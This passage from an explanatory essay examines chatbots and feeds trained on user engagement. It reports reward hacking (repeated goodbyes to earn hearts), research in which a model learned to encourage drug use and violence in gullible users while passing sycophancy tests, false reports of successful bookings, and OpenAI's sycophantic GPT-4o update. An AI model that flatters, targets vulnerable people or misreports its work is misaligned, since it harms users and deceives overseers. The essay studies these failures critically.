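A feed that doesn't profile the viewer need not be chronological, and it can still rank by engagement, as a list of the most-liked videos in a country does. The demand on TikTok is almost the reverse, since a feed built on a person's stated interests could satisfy the Commission's concern about viewing time while remaining highly personal.

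In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choice of a non-profiled feed on Facebook and Instagram. The digital-rights group Bits of Freedom had complained that the apps returned people to the profiled feed when they reopened them. Meta said it would appeal.

Australia has proposed a similar opt-out, separate from its ban on social media accounts for under-16s, which took effect in December 2025. In the six-country survey, only one in five people said they would switch personalisation off. If people did as they said, most of the audience would still have personalised feeds, and creators would have little reason to stop writing for those feeds.

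## Chatbots and generated feeds trained on user reactions

A feed can only choose among existing posts and videos. A chatbot writes each reply for one person, so training it on people's reactions changes the content and not just the order in which people see it. A feed can flatter someone only if its pool contains a suitable post, but a chatbot can praise that person's own business plan.

Language models first learn to predict text. Developers then train them by rewarding some replies over others, usually with a reward model that predicts which reply a paid rater would prefer. They can add users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up, to that reward. They can also A/B test several finished versions and release the one that people come back to most. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a forum post, argues that this selection could favour keeping users over helping them, even if nobody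 trains the model to keep them. Advertising gives chatbot developers the same financial incentive to keep users that it gives companies that run feeds.

### Training for hearts at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on the heart emojis users gave its replies. Only about one message in 1,000 got a heart, but new users who gave more hearts were more likely to still be active in their second week. The researchers trained a model to predict hearts, much as a ranking model predicts likes, and cite YouTube's and Facebook's recommenders as precedents.

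They then trained three versions of the chatbot, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety but with different weights on predicted hearts. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
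| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what it was meant to capture. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The version with the highest weight sometimes generated repeated goodbyes while people were still typing. Both versions trained on hearts also generated about half as many follow-up questions, so training for one kind of engagement can reduce another.

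Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The model that predicted them was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment with this kind of training. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B, a small language model from Meta, on conversations with users played by other language models. Some users were tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, some asked about politics, and some wanted to book a trip but could not see that the booking tool had failed. After each round, the researchers made replies with good ratings more likely and those with bad ratings less likely.

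At first, every simulated user gave ratings that could reward harmful replies. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use and violence and telling them that failed bookings had succeeded.

The researchers then made the therapy-style conversations more realistic by having only 2% of users reward the chatbot for encouraging harmful plans. Background text included hints that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged their plans and gave everyone else sensible advice. Training would favour this behaviour because it can please all users, whereas sensible advice for everyone would please 98% and encouragement for everyone would please 2%.

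Safeguards only partly helped. Standard safety examples had little effect in these conversations, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training often reduced the harm. In the booking test, however, this led the chatbot to stop inventing successful bookings and instead discourage people from travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather. Common tests for flattery and toxicity also failed to distinguish the model trained with 2% susceptible users from the original, probably because the test questions lacked the cues that triggered the harmful replies.

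This experiment is good evidence that a language model can learn to treat susceptible people differently, but it doesn't show how often that happens in real products. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harm, and the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Similar behaviour appeared in a model with 27 billion parameters, which is still small. Unlike the simulations of recommenders that shift people's tastes, this experiment used a real language model and simulated only the users.

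### From targeting to general flattery

*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) studies training for user satisfaction when some users are at fault in the situation they describe and others are not. Such training could make the model worse at telling who is at fault, or more willing to take anyone's side. The title suggests the second effect. If a model cannot identify which users want validation, it cannot target them. In theory, training then fits it to the average user, so people who would have preferred honesty also get more validation.

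Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that training increases it, to a first approximation, if replies that endorse the user's belief earn a higher average reward than replies that don't. In a simple case with two possible replies, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by

e^(s × g)

where g is the difference in reward and s is the strength of the training. Suppose a user is wrong and the model initially agrees half the time. With g = 0.2 and s = 1, it agrees 55% of the time after training. With s = 5, it agrees 73% of the time, although the raters' bias is no larger. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting just enough reward from agreeing replies to stop the increase, which in this example is 0.2. To do this, a developer must be able to recognise which replies endorse the user's belief.

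*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. Even brief conversations with sycophantic models left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. People also trusted these models more, so a company that follows its users' ratings has little reason to reduce the flattery. The study doesn't establish that training on user reactions caused the sycophancy, since models may also learn it from the text they are first trained on.

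### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions.

OpenAI had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also believes the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users can favour agreeable replies.

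An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs-up score is multiplied by 0.1 and added to the main score, the honest reply wins by 0.84 to 0.69. With a weight of 0.5, the flattering reply wins by 1.05 to 1.00. Changing the weight changes which reply wins, just as it can change which post ranks first in a feed.

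The A/B test did not catch the sycophancy, because the users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and went by the users' response. According to four OpenAI employees cited in a *New York Times* investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), people were also more likely to return daily to this version.

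OpenAI's explanation is plausible and goes against its own interest, but the company called it an early assessment and did not report a comparison with the same update trained without the thumbs ratings. The problem also predated the update, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also described the March version it went back to as too sycophantic.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. We can't tell from these cases how many of the crises would have happened anyway. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but this figure also doesn't measure how many cases ChatGPT caused.

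### Companions, generated posts and agents

In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe the models behind Meta's AI characters, which people can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, as "optimized directly for product engagement metrics". Paid annotators chose the more engaging of two replies, and the researchers used predictions of those choices to train the model. They then tested each new version on users for a week. Seven of eight versions increased engagement, raising how regularly people used the characters by up to 8.8% and how much they used them by up to 19.4%.

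The remaining version failed because training had optimised its replies for the reward model's scores rather than for people's preferences. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored its replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, but use fell by 2.9% in the live test. Meta now treats a rate above 65% as a warning. It also avoids using thumbs-up predictions as a direct reward, partly because people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when flattery is common. These precautions protect the engagement figures, but the tests did not measure whether people felt better or worse after spending more time with the characters.

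Other evidence on companionship is mixed. Nie and colleagues cite research that found AI companions reduce loneliness. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have caused these outcomes, or lonely people may have talked to ChatGPT more. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to assign people at random to companions trained with and without an engagement reward.

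There is less evidence on AI-generated feeds. In an ordinary feed, creators have to work out what the ranking rewards, but a generator could learn it directly from viewers' reactions. *RLNVR* (2025), which describes training a language model on engagement, warns that engagement alone may teach a model to write sensational or clickbait posts, so it adds quality requirements and penalties for lack of variety. When the model behind Meta's characters began to send images that users had not asked for, regular use rose by 2.1%, although other changes in that version contributed. Neither example shows how an endless feed of generated video would affect viewers.

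Bekavac and Mayer quote Mark Zuckerberg telling investors that Meta is "merging LLMs with the recommendation systems" behind Facebook, Instagram, Threads and its ads. X's Grok-based ranker is a step in that direction, and *OpenOneRec Technical Report* (2025), from Kuaishou, describes a fuller merger. Its models have a vocabulary that includes both words and semantic IDs for videos and products, so they can continue a viewing history with another video or with a sentence. If a user asks for "something relaxing", the model can recommend an existing video and explain the choice.

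Time spent is a poor measure for personal agents, which carry out tasks for a user, because they can work while the person is away. A company would have to rely more on ratings and return visits. But people often see only the agent's report of what it did, as in the booking test by Williams and colleagues, where false reports of success earned good ratings. The test points to a risk in training agents on such feedback, but it does not show that agents on sale behave this way.

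### The reply about time spent

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it cares more about whether people do what they came to do than about time spent or clicks. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026), it promised that ads would not influence answers and stated, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

This can be true even if the company optimises for engagement, because return visits are a form of engagement. OpenAI acknowledges that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and argues that they return because ChatGPT is useful. But the flattering update also did well on daily returns, so return visits do not prove usefulness.

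OpenAI's later conduct supports both sides. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users complained that it was colder. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

Since ChatGPT began carrying ads, OpenAI has earned more when people have more conversations, even if the ad system never alters an answer. Advertisers can pay per view or per click, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a language model infers what the person wants from the conversation and runs the ad auction. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, from October 2026, reports 1.2 billion weekly users and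 ads in 89 countries. By early December, ads were earning $3 billion on an annualized basis, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). That is only $2.50 a year per weekly user, and the figure followed a spike on Cyber Monday.

Release records would be a good test of OpenAI's claim. For each update, the company could publish which versions it tested, how each did on return visits, user ratings and sycophancy, and which one it chose. Its claim would be much stronger if it regularly rejected the version with the most return visits because another gave better answers. It could also randomly assign users to models trained with or without user ratings, then check after several months whether users in each group had finished their tasks, received accurate advice and felt their time was well spent.

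### Recommenders as an early case of misaligned AI

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues something other than what people intended. Russell's argument about predictable users is part of a broader claim that recommenders were an early, large-scale case of misalignment.

Chatbots and recommendation systems have much in common. Developers of both train on something they can count instead of what they want. YouTube's ranking by clicks rewarded misleading thumbnails, and Meta's training of a chatbot on heart reactions produced needless goodbyes, though neither company wanted these results. Both kinds of system also learn from reactions to their own output, and the final test can have the same flaw as the training, as when users approved of the flattering GPT-4o. The scale is also similar. In a system with 1.2 billion weekly users, a problem that affects one person in a thousand affects 1.2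 million people.

Ranking models and chatbots are less comparable in what they can do. A ranking model can promote a false post, but it cannot write one for a particular reader or claim to have booked a flight. Russell's argument also assumes that the system is trained for long-run results, and many ranking models are not.

People also choose a feed's weights, as Facebook did for the angry reaction. A feed that keeps people watching may be working as the company intended. In that case the conflict is between the company and its users, and better control over the system would not resolve it. "Misaligned" is a fair description from the user's side, but it can obscure that someone chose the objective and could change it.

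Developers also choose the reward weights for chatbots, which is why OpenAI could reverse its update so quickly, but the replies that earn the reward emerge from training. When Williams and colleagues tried to remove the harmful behaviour, some of their safeguards only made it subtler. Outsiders would also learn less from a chatbot's published reward weights than from a feed's. To find replies that appear only with certain users, a tester needs conversations like those in training, and usually only the developer has them.
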